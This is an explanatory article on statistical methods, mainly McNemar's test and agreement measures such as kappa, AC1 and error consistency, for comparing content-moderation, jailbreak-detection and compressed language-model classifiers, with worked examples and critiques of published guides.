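To find out which versions to trust, Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each would wrongly report a difference at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios where the two true proportions were equal. Each scenario had 10 to 100 pairs, and they worked through every possible outcome instead of simulating random ones. They also calculated how many pairs each version needs to detect a real difference 80% of the time. The last column below gives this number for a difference of 25 percentage points, averaged over 15 settings.

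| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |

"The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data" (Fagerland et al., 2013) recommends the mid-p version, or the uncorrected one for evaluators who can accept a false-positive rate slightly above 5%. It advises against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected version. A more complicated exact test, which considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs, did about as well as mid-p but requires specialised software.

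These results contradict the traditional advice to use the exact test for small samples and the uncorrected statistic for large ones. The uncorrected statistic exceeded 5% in only 3.7% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, but in 52% of those with 65 or more, though never by much. MedCalc's textbook and the documentation for mlxtend's *mcnemar*, a Python tool, still recommend the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items. The Python tool also applies the continuity correction by default.

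However, only the exact test keeps the risk of a false positive at or below 5% for every number of discordant items. A fair coin tossed 22 times gives a split of 6 to 16 or more uneven 5.2% of the time, yet the mid-p version counts a 6 to 16 split as significant. Mid-p's false positive rates stayed below 5% in the scenarios because they average over samples with different numbers of discordant items, and for many of those numbers mid-p is stricter. An evaluator who has to defend a claim of superiority to a sceptical regulator may want the exact test's guarantee. Most platforms also lose something by overlooking a better classifier, so mid-p is the better default for them.

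Recent papers use different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected statistic, while *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) uses the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The choice makes little difference when there are many discordant items. For a split of 100 to 140, the uncorrected p-value is 0.010 and the corrected one is 0.012. When there are few discordant items, an evaluator should choose the version before counting them and name it in the results.

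### Variation between training runs

Both the news-bias paper and Stata's tutorial cite Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998). Dietterich compared five ways of testing which of two learning algorithms (programs that produce classifiers from examples) gives more accurate results. McNemar's test and the separate-groups method require training each algorithm only once, while the other three require training it many times on different parts of the data. In simulations, the separate-groups method reported false differences too often when the two algorithms failed on different kinds of items. It behaved better on real data, where Dietterich suspected that most algorithms fail on similar items, but it was poor at detecting real differences.

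Dietterich therefore recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that are impractical to train more than once. For those that can run ten times, he preferred a test that splits the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other. This test was slightly better at detecting real differences, and it also measures how much the results depend on the training examples. He called these conclusions tentative because the experiments on real data covered only two algorithms and three datasets.

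McNemar's test compares two trained classifiers, so it doesn't account for that dependence. Another training run, with different examples or a different random seed, might have produced a better or worse classifier. Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator is choosing. Dietterich contrasts a company that makes an instrument with one built-in blood-cell classifier with a company whose email program keeps retraining a junk-mail filter for each user. McNemar's test directly suits the instrument maker, which needs the best classifier. The email company has to choose the best learning algorithm, and a single training run is weak evidence about that.

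A platform that adopts classifier B as supplied is in the same position as the instrument maker, while a developer who claims that a new training method is better is in the same position as the email company. For the developer, the variation between training runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained a language model with the same data and settings but different seeds. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from using a limited set of test questions, which is the only kind McNemar's test accounts for.

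Repeating only part of the training may not capture all of this variation. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analysed 125 runs of a language model with different seeds for pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) and fine-tuning (the short second stage, on a particular task). The fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variance on all three tasks, but the pretraining seed accounted for about 38% on two of them. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model several times would miss the variance from pretraining.

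If a platform retrains B on its own posts after the evaluation, the result is a new classifier, so the old values of b and c no longer apply. The platform has to run the retrained version on the labelled items and count b and c again.

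## Does McNemar's test detect disagreement when accuracy is equal?

McNemar's test does not detect disagreement between classifiers that are equally accurate on the sample. If two classifiers have the same sensitivity, then b_H = c_H, so McNemar's statistic is zero and the exact p-value is 1. This holds whether they disagree on two harmful items or on a fifth of them, as they do in the example with 500 harmful items when their errors never coincide. The same is true of the benign items when the specificities are equal.

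### The statistic and the amount of disagreement

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) compares measures of agreement between two raters on invented tables. In one table the raters agree on 180 of 200 items, and in another they agree on only 20. McNemar's statistic is zero for both because the disagreements split evenly, 10 to 10 in the first table and 90 to 90 in the second. McNemar designed the test to compare two percentages, and for that purpose an even split should count as no difference. Silveira and Siqueira report that epidemiologists use the test to measure agreement, and conclude that it is problematic for that use.

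If there are no discordant items, the formula becomes 0/0. Kübler and colleagues' program for testing compressed language models treats this case as no evidence of a difference.

Even if classifiers A and B would be equally sensitive in the long run, chance usually gives one of them a small lead on a sample. Because their sensitivity is equal, each discordant item is equally likely to move b − c up or down by one. After n discordant items, the average value of (b − c)² is n. Dividing by b + c, which is also n, gives an average statistic of 1, whether n is 10 or 10,000. Two equally sensitive classifiers that frequently disagree therefore produce a significant result about as often as two that seldom disagree, roughly 5% of the time.

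When one classifier is more accurate, more disagreement makes its lead harder to detect, as the p-values for B's lead of ten prompts showed. An evaluator may therefore mistake a high p-value for a sign of agreement when it is partly the result of frequent disagreement.

The statistic also does not depend on the total number of items. A split of 10 to 20 gives 3.33 whether the sample has 200 items or 200,000, although the disagreement rate is 15% in the first case and 0.015% in the second.

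### Misleading descriptions of the test

People often introduce McNemar's test with two medical tests that have identical sensitivity and specificity. They say that the two may still not be equivalent, that we have to find out where they disagree, and that McNemar's test is based on doing so.

The warning is correct that classifiers with equal scores can still disagree a great deal, but the suggestion that McNemar's test would reveal this is mistaken. The statistic is zero for both the sick and the healthy patients exactly when sensitivity and specificity are identical. A doctor who ran the test to find out whether the two classifiers were interchangeable would get a p-value of 1 both times, and might wrongly conclude that they were. The disagreement is visible in the paired table, which lists b and c separately.

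McNemar's test can detect differences that cancel out in the total, but only if the evaluator first divides the items into categories. Suppose A catches 50 harmful posts that B misses, and B catches 50 that A misses. If these posts split 40 to 10 in A's favour on fraud and 40 to 10 in B's favour on racist abuse, the statistic is 18 in each category, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The test detects the differences because the classifiers' sensitivities are unequal within each category.

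*Comparison Card for McNemar*, the documentation for a version of the test from the machine-learning company Hugging Face, wrongly labels the two discordant counts "sensitivity" and "specificity". Someone who took the labels literally might put classifier A's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 into the formula. The result, about 0.013, would be meaningless and would not depend on classifier B.

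Hugging Face also describes the comparison as calculating the proportion of responses on which two classifiers disagree. The card's own example contradicts this. It has three items, and the classifiers disagree on one of them, so the proportion is a third. The outputs are a statistic of 1 and a p-value of 0.32. (The exact test would give a p-value of 1, because a single coin toss can't be evidence of bias.)

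*Hemolysis detection for ethanol measurement in whole blood samples before centrifugation* evaluates a device for spotting blood samples with burst red cells. It describes McNemar's test more accurately, as a test for bias, meaning that one method consistently gives larger values than the other. It treats agreement and Cohen's kappa as separate calculations. Ausvet's *Compare two tests*, an online calculator for diagnostic tests, also gives measures of agreement alongside McNemar's statistic.

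### Measures of agreement

Several measures do describe how far two classifiers agree. Take a new invented sample of 100 harmful and 900 benign posts, on which A and B both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Harmful posts | Benign posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Only A flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Only B flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Both pass | 10 | 840 | 850 |
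| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

McNemar's statistic is zero for the harmful posts and zero for the benign ones.

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate:

disagreement rate = (b + c) / N

Here the two classifiers disagree on 50 of 1,000 posts, or 5%. They disagree on 20% of harmful posts and 3.3% of benign ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign posts. Measuring the overall rate doesn't require reference labels, so a platform can run both classifiers on a day's traffic and count how often their verdicts differ.

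#### Cohen's kappa and rare flags

Two classifiers that pass nearly everything will agree on most posts even if they flag posts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the share of posts on which the classifiers would agree if each flagged posts at its usual rate but independently of the other. A and B each flag 12.5% of the posts, so the expected agreement is 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.781. The observed agreement is 0.95, which gives a kappa of 0.77.

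Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), approving 52 and rejecting one, but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the agreements to 27 approvals and 26 rejections, leaving the disagreements the same, and kappa rose to 0.77. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.059 both times, because the seven disagreements still split 6 to 1.

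*ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating question-answering systems, explains that when nearly all items get the same label, the expected agreement comes close to the observed agreement, so kappa depends almost entirely on the few items with the rarer label. This matters for platforms because harmful posts are usually rare. If A and B kept the same error patterns on traffic that was 1% harmful instead of 10%, their disagreement rate would fall from 5% to 3.5%, which looks like an improvement, but kappa would also fall from 0.77 to 0.68, which suggests weaker agreement.

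Majumdar and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 for models applying Bluesky's policy. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the classifiers flag. This estimate shrinks as flags become rarer, so AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. For A and B, AC1 is 0.94.

Silveira and Siqueira examined more than a million possible tables and recommend AC1 and an older measure called G. They found that kappa failed in many extreme cases, for example when one cell of the table was empty. However, G equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

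AC1 can also be misleadingly high in content moderation. In the second column below, two classifiers each flag 30 of 1,000 posts, but have only 5 flagged posts in common.

| Measure | A and B (both flag 100, both pass 850) | Rare flags (both flag 5, both pass 945) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 5% | 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Positive agreement | 80% | 17% |
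| Negative agreement | 97% | 97% |

AC1 is slightly higher in the second column because of the 945 posts that both classifiers pass. But a platform that replaced one classifier with the other would stop flagging 25 of the 30 posts it now flags. Kappa is more informative than AC1 here because it depends on rare items, though its values still can't be compared across samples with different shares of harmful posts.

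#### Positive and negative agreement

The last two rows of that table are easier to interpret. They measure agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately:

positive agreement = 2 × (both flag) / (2 × (both flag) + b + c)

negative agreement = 2 × (both pass) / (2 × (both pass) + b + c)

For A and B, positive agreement is 200/250, or 80%. Because they flag equal numbers of posts, each flags 80% of the posts the other flags. Negative agreement is 1,700/1,750, or 97%.

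Kowalska and colleagues recommend these measures because a single summary can hide poor agreement on a rare but important category. Their vets had 94% positive agreement (on approvals) but only 22% negative agreement (on rejections). For a platform with few harmful posts, positive agreement is probably the most useful number to report next to the disagreement rate, since the many posts that any reasonable classifier would pass don't inflate it.

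#### Agreement in errors

None of these measures separates agreement due to accuracy from agreement due to shared weaknesses. Two accurate classifiers often agree because both are usually right. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares computer vision models with people, two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors already agree on 90.5% of items.

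*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a measure called error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It is Cohen's kappa again, but calculated on whether each verdict is right or wrong instead of on the verdicts themselves. If both classifiers have the same accuracy a, the formula simplifies to:

error consistency = 1 − disagreement rate / (2a(1 − a))

The denominator is the disagreement rate expected if the classifiers' errors were independent. The measure is therefore 1 if the classifiers make exactly the same errors, 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected under independence.

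A and B each make 65 errors on the 1,000 posts, so both have an accuracy of 93.5%. They are both wrong on 40 posts, but if their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 4. Their error consistency is 1 − 0.05/0.122, or 0.59, overall, with 0.38 on harmful posts and 0.65 on benign posts. B repeats most of A's false alarms but only half of its misses, and a platform could not learn this from the four scores or McNemar's test.

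The toxicity models that Gomez and colleagues retrained with different random seeds have even higher error consistency, about 0.75 if each model was as accurate as the reference model.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency is undefined when neither classifier makes any errors, and that a gap in accuracy restricts the values it can take. Even when the two accuracies are equal, the lowest possible value depends on how high they are. It is about −0.05 for two classifiers that are 95% accurate and −1 for two that are 50% accurate. A value slightly below zero can therefore mean that two very accurate classifiers have no errors in common.

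### The dispute over flips

Researchers who compress language models disagree about whether it matters if the compressed model makes different errors but the same number of them. Compression stores a model's numbers with less precision or removes parts of the model. A flip is a question that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Two flag-or-pass classifiers disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the flip rate is the same quantity as their disagreement rate.

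Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of reducing the precision of Llama 2 and Yi chat models. On seven sets of questions, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. When they removed layers from the end of a model, flips increased almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy on exam questions barely changed at first.

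Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why a damaged model corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. In the largest Llama 2 model, the probability of the top answer exceeded that of the runner-up by an average of 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the right answers on the exam questions and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

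Accuracy stays the same when as many verdicts change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is more likely when a classifier has only two possible verdicts, because a wrong verdict that changes always becomes right. If compression changed 1% of the right verdicts and 9% of the wrong ones, a classifier with 90% accuracy would stay at 90%, although 1.8% of its verdicts would change.

Dutta and colleagues argue that compression is supposed to produce a model that behaves like the original, so developers should measure how much the two differ as well as how accurate each is. They present evidence that flips indicate losses that multiple-choice accuracy misses. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks that GPT-4 graded out of 10, the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43, while its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23.

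This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two compressed versions of a smaller Llama 2 model beat their original by about 0.3 points, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could explain much of the larger model's loss. The agreement among the larger model's six compressed versions doesn't rule this out, because all six are compared with the same original score, which may have been high by chance. The researchers also read the answers and found clear deterioration, but they acknowledge that this assessment was subjective. They describe flips as only a warning, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the model's real task closely resembles the test.

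#### Flips without any compression

Kübler and colleagues reply that a model can flip answers even when nobody has changed the model. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same settings, 1.3% of the answers flipped. Using different software, fewer processors or a different type of processor flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary with the equipment and with the other requests the computer is handling.

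Such flips should favour neither run. Both runs come from the same model, so either could equally well have come first, and b and c have the same expected value. A loss of quality, by contrast, makes b larger than c. Kübler and colleagues therefore look at the imbalance, using a one-sided exact version of McNemar's test:

| Version compared with the original | Flips | Only original right (b) | Only new version right (c) | Change in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value |
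|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different processor | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache (KV-FP8) | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit model (w8a8) | 4.2% | 485 | 362 | −0.61 | 0.00001 |

The cache in the fourth row holds intermediate results for the text that the model has already processed. The third and fourth rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the fourth shows a loss of accuracy. The last row has less than half as many flips as the third, yet its loss is clear. (The larger model answered 20,282 questions, because the researchers left out one set of maths problems that their software couldn't score properly.)

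Fixed limits would have given the wrong answer in these cases. Dutta and colleagues call accuracy differences of up to 2% negligible and flip rates of 5% or more significant. Both real losses would count as negligible under the accuracy limit. The flip-rate limit would flag the FP8 model, which lost no measurable accuracy, but not the 70B model.

#### What each side is right about

The figures from Kübler and colleagues show that the flip rate is a poor test for a loss of accuracy, but the FP8 model still behaves differently from the original. Its flip rate of 8.7% is about three times the highest rate for the uncompressed model, so ordinary rounding differences can't account for most of it. Compression changed which questions the model gets right, and the gains and losses happened to balance.

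Kübler and colleagues object that there is no principled null hypothesis for flips, because some always occur. But the flip rate from rerunning the original version is a reasonable baseline. An evaluator could test whether a new version flips more answers than a rerun does, and separately test whether it gets fewer answers right. Dutta and colleagues are mainly concerned with changes in behaviour, which the first test measures, and Kübler and colleagues with accuracy, which the second measures.

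Both studies used general language benchmarks of subjects such as maths, science and common sense, so their flip rates don't show how often a compressed harmful-content classifier would change its verdicts. Even in Kübler and colleagues' tests, the rates varied greatly by task. When they reran the unchanged model, 328 of the 331 flips were on maths problems, and four of the six question sets had none. This is probably because the model writes out a solution to each maths problem, so a tiny difference near the start can lead to a different answer. A classifier that reasons in writing before its verdict, like gpt-oss-safeguard, may likewise be less repeatable than one that only computes a score.

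A platform can measure its baseline rate of disagreement by running classifier A twice on the same posts. If the two runs differ on 0.2% of posts, and A and B differ on 5%, nearly all of the disagreement comes from changing the classifier. If the two runs differ on 4%, much of the disagreement would have occurred without replacing A.

How much disagreement matters when b and c are equal depends on why the platform wants to switch classifiers. A platform that compresses its classifier to save money presumably wants the same decisions, so every changed verdict is unwanted. A platform looking for a more accurate classifier expects many verdicts to change and needs to know whether the changes are mostly corrections. McNemar's test is useful only for this second purpose. The platform compressing its classifier needs the disagreement rate, and should read a sample of the posts whose verdicts changed.

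## How should sensitivity and specificity be compared?

An evaluator should run McNemar's test twice, once on the harmful items and once on the benign ones. A classifier's sensitivity is its share of correct verdicts on harmful items, so the first test checks whether the two classifiers have equal sensitivity. The second checks whether they have equal specificity, which is the share of correct verdicts on benign items. McNemar's test is therefore a way of comparing sensitivity and specificity, though people sometimes treat it as an alternative to that comparison.

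*Does McNemar's test compare the sensitivities and specificities of two diagnostic tests?* gives a theoretical basis for testing the two groups separately. It covers both medical tests that fail independently and the more realistic case of tests that tend to fail on the same people.

In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, B's sensitivity is 5 points higher than A's and its specificity is 1 point lower. The uncorrected McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.068 for the sensitivities and 0.27 for the specificities, so either difference could be due to chance. An evaluator can get very different results from the same verdicts by ignoring the pairing or by mixing harmful and benign items in one table.

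### The chance error in a paired difference

Take a larger sample of 500 harmful prompts, of which A catches 440 (88%) and B catches 455 (91%). A method that ignores the pairing treats these as results from two separate groups of 500 prompts and adds their variances (the squares of their standard errors). With sensitivities s_A and s_B and n prompts:

unpaired variance = [s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)] / n

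With this formula, B's 3-point lead has a standard error of 1.94 points and a p-value of 0.12. The formula uses only the totals, so the result doesn't depend on which prompts each classifier misses.

For the paired version, give each prompt a score of +1 if only B catches it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (c − b)/n, which is B's lead. The average of the squared scores is (b + c)/n, because each discordant prompt contributes 1. Subtracting the square of the average score gives the variance of a single score, and dividing by n gives the variance of the average:

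paired variance = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n²

The totals of 440 and 455 are consistent with many paired tables. In the left column below, the classifiers miss mostly the same prompts, while in the right column they never miss the same one.

| 500 harmful prompts | b_H = 5, c_H = 20 | b_H = 45, c_H = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 40 | 0 |
| Unpaired standard error | 1.94 points | 1.94 points |
| Paired standard error | 0.99 points | 2.04 points |
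| Unpaired p-value | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| McNemar p-value, uncorrected | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| McNemar p-value, exact | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| 95% interval for B's lead | 1.0 to 5.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 points |

The paired test gives strong evidence for B in the left column and little in the right. An evaluator who used the unpaired test would probably reject a better classifier in the left-column case.

McNemar's statistic omits the term (b − c)²/n because its chance error is calculated as if the true difference were zero. The omission hardly matters here, since the term is 0.45 and b + c is 25 or 105. A confidence interval has to include the term because it is calculated without that assumption. For the intervals in the table, we added 1 to both b and c, and therefore 2 to n, before applying the formula. *Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020), which describes a program for comparing two medical tests, uses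 this adjustment on the recommendation of Fagerland and colleagues.

The two variance formulas are related through the covariance, which measures how far the classifiers tend to be right on the same items:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × (share both right − s_A × s_B) / n

If the errors are independent, the share of prompts that both classifiers get right is s_A × s_B, and the two formulas agree. In the left column, both catch 87% of the prompts, compared with the 80.1% expected under independence, so pairing reduces the variance. In the right column, both catch only 79%, so pairing increases the variance.

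For most pairs of models, a paired test needs less data than an unpaired one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions. The paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15). This factor was close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, because they make an evaluation better at detecting real differences without extra data.

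An evaluator can also lose the pairing by choosing the wrong test. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, warns that neither the chi-squared test of association nor Fisher's exact test takes pairing into account. When applied to a paired table, the chi-squared test of association tests whether A's errors are related to B's. For the right column of the table above, it gives a p-value of 0.009. The result is significant because the classifiers share fewer misses than expected by chance, but it doesn't show which classifier is better.

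### Overlapping confidence intervals

Evaluators often report each classifier's score with its own confidence interval, but an overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the classifiers are equally sensitive. For the 500 prompts, A's 95% interval runs from 85.2% to 90.8%, and B's from 88.5% to 93.5%. These intervals overlap in both columns of the table, including the left one, where McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.003.

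Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap would be a poor way to compare the scores even if A and B were tested on separate groups of prompts. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, not 0.05, because two independent scores are seldom both off by their full margin of error in opposite directions.

Comparing separate intervals and testing the difference directly diverge further when the data are paired. An interval for A alone includes uncertainty about whether the sample contained unusually hard prompts. Most of that uncertainty cancels out in the difference because both classifiers saw the same prompts. *The Cost of Language* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses separate intervals to describe accuracies and McNemar's test to judge whether an intervention changed a model's accuracy on the same items. An evaluation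 that ranks several models also has to allow for the number of comparisons, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) found in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, with six models and 1,497 questions.

If the two classifiers' separate confidence intervals don't overlap, the paired interval for the difference also excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can never be larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

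A high p-value from the correct test doesn't show that the classifiers perform equally well either. In the right column, the interval for B's lead over A runs from −1 to 7 points, so B could be slightly worse than A or considerably better.

### When the unpaired test is too lenient

Ignoring the pairing usually makes an evaluator too cautious, but it makes them not cautious enough if the classifiers share fewer errors than expected by chance. Suppose B catches 459 of the 500 prompts (91.8%), including all 60 that A misses. Then b_H is 41 and c_H is 60. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, while McNemar's test gives 0.059.

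The size of this effect depends on how accurate the classifiers are. If both have a sensitivity s of at least one half, the unpaired variance is 2s(1 − s)/n. The true variance is largest when the errors never coincide, and is then 2(1 − s)/n, so the unpaired formula understates it by a factor of at most 1/s. With large samples, the risk of a false positive then rises from the intended 5% to these levels:

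| Sensitivity of both classifiers | Highest false-positive rate of the unpaired test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.3% |
| 63% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% |

The problem is therefore serious only for weak classifiers that specialise in different kinds of harm, such as one that catches mostly fraud and another that catches mostly racist abuse.

Such cases are probably rare, and errors that look different often coincide more than chance would predict. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Two very different classifiers, one based on word frequencies and one on a small neural network, were each wrong on about 4% of the prompts. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped by about 4% at most, but they overlapped by 23%. The paper concluded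 that the two fail on largely separate prompts, yet an unpaired test would have been too cautious even for this pair.

### When only the totals survive

An evaluator can't run McNemar's test without the individual verdicts, which are often unavailable because developers publish only overall scores. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, includes unpaired tests for this situation, but their p-values assume that the errors are independent. The evaluator can also work out the range of possible McNemar p-values from the totals. If A catches 440 of 500 harmful samples and B catches 455, the p-value could be anything from 0.0001, if B catches everything A does, to 0.14, if they never miss the same sample, so these totals alone can't show whether B's lead is more than luck.

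An evaluator must not invent the pairs. University of Virginia Library's *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Binary Diagnostic Tests* is a useful guide to the commands for running separate tests of sensitivity and specificity in R, a statistics program, but its example makes this mistake. The example compares a bacterial culture with a history of earlier flare-ups as predictors of severe lung infections in 11,960 people with cystic fibrosis. It starts from a separate table for each predictor, builds two columns of results, each with the positive results listed first, and matches them row by row.

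This procedure assumes the predictors agree as often as the totals allow. Among the people who had no severe infection, 123 had a positive culture and 1,342 had a history of flare-ups, and the guide treats all 123 as having both. The discordant counts are then 1,219 and 0, and McNemar's statistic is 1,219. If nobody had both, the statistic would be 1,014, so the conclusion is the same either way in this example.

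If the classifiers' scores were closer, the same shortcut could determine the test result. For the 500 harmful prompts, it would always give discordant counts of 0 and 15 and a p-value of 0.0001, even if the true counts were 45 and 60.

### Mixing harmful and benign items

The evaluation by Majhi and colleagues shows what can happen when harmful and benign prompts are counted in the same table. One of their test sets has 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, drawn from collections they had kept out of one of their training sets. We take Mamba-GPU, the small neural network, as classifier A and PromptGuard, a compact classifier from Meta, as classifier B.

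Across all 3,296 prompts, Mamba-GPU was right and PromptGuard wrong on 59, while PromptGuard was right and Mamba-GPU wrong on 81. The exact p-value is 0.076, and Majhi and colleagues describe the two models as statistically indistinguishable. They add that the models are not interchangeable in practice, because PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign prompts, while Mamba-GPU passed 58 of them.

The researchers don't give separate tables for harmful and benign prompts, but we can infer them from the reported figures. PromptGuard was never right on a benign prompt, so the counts of benign prompts that only one classifier got right must be 58 for Mamba-GPU and 0 for PromptGuard. Subtracting these from the pooled counts leaves 1 and 81 on the harmful prompts. These counts imply sensitivities of 97.5% for Mamba-GPU and nearly 100% for PromptGuard, which match the published values.

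| What the table counts | Only Mamba-GPU | Only PromptGuard | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all prompts (published) | 59 | 81 | 0.076 |
| Correct flags, harmful prompts (inferred) | 1 | 81 | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Correct passes, benign prompts (inferred) | 58 | 0 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Flags, all prompts (inferred) | 1 | 139 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The separate tests show that PromptGuard is clearly more sensitive, by 2.5 percentage points, and that Mamba-GPU is clearly more specific, by 58 points. In the pooled table, these differences mostly cancel out. PromptGuard classifies 80 more harmful prompts correctly and Mamba-GPU classifies 58 more benign ones correctly, which leaves PromptGuard ahead by 22.

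A pooled test compares overall accuracy, so its result depends on how many benign prompts the researchers included. If both classifiers kept the same error rates on 138 benign prompts instead of 100, Mamba-GPU's lead on them would be 80, equal to PromptGuard's lead on the harmful prompts, and the pooled statistic would be zero. With 1,000 benign prompts, the discordant counts would be 581 and 81, strongly in favour of Mamba-GPU. With 10, they would be about 7 and 81, strongly in favour of PromptGuard.

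Majhi and colleagues' results on another test set, with 3,168 harmful prompts and 2,756 benign ones, confirm that the mix matters. PromptGuard was again more sensitive, at 99.1% against Mamba-GPU's 95.6%, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 95% of the benign prompts. This time the pooled counts favoured Mamba-GPU by 2,533 to 127. That result alone doesn't show that PromptGuard caught more of the harmful prompts.

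A significant pooled result can also hide a loss of specificity. On the test set with 100 benign prompts, Mamba-GPU alone classified 3,064 prompts correctly, and Google's ShieldGemma alone classified 44 correctly. ShieldGemma's published scores imply that it passed all 100 benign prompts, so 42 of those 44 were benign. Its specificity was 100%, against 58% for Mamba-GPU, a difference far too large to be chance. Mamba-GPU would still be the easy choice here, because ShieldGemma caught only 1.7% of the harmful prompts.

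F1 has a similar weakness when nearly all the items are harmful. PromptGuard scored 0.984 and Mamba-GPU 0.981, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers point out that flagging every item would have scored 0.985.

### Counting flags instead of correct verdicts

The last row of the Mamba-GPU table compares how often the two classifiers flag a prompt, whether or not they are right to do so. A prompt that only A flags is either a harmful one that only A gets right or a benign one that only B gets right:

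only A flags = b_H + c_N

only B flags = c_H + b_N

For Mamba-GPU and PromptGuard, this gives 1 + 0 = 1 and 81 + 58 = 139. Pooling correct verdicts made the two differences cancel, but here they add because PromptGuard flags more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The test clearly shows that PromptGuard flags more prompts, but the same counts could come from a classifier that caught 138 more harmful prompts or one that raised 138 more false alarms.

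*Operating with Data* uses a table of this kind to compare two heart scans in 36 patients. Five patients were positive only on computed tomography, and 9 only on magnetic resonance imaging. Like MedCalc's example with a blood test and ultrasound, the table has no reference diagnosis, so McNemar's test can't show which scan is more accurate.

In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, the three kinds of table give these results:

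| What the table counts | Only A | Only B | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags, harmful prompts | 10 | 20 | 0.068 |
| Correct passes, benign prompts | 30 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Correct verdicts, all prompts | 40 | 42 | 0.83 |
| Flags, all prompts | 32 | 50 | 0.047 |

Only the comparison of flags gives a p-value below 0.05. This result suggests that B would flag more prompts than A on traffic with the same mix, but an evaluator who confused flags with correct verdicts might report that B is significantly better. The result is useful to a platform whose staff review every flag, and the comparison does not need reference labels.

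Applying McNemar's test to a table of one classifier's verdicts against the reference labels is also a mistake. The discordant counts are then the classifier's missed harmful prompts and its false alarms. Classifier A has 40 of each, so the statistic would be zero, even though A misses a fifth of the harmful prompts. Used this way, the test only tests whether the classifier flags as many prompts as are harmful, and the result depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the sample.

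### Combining the two measures

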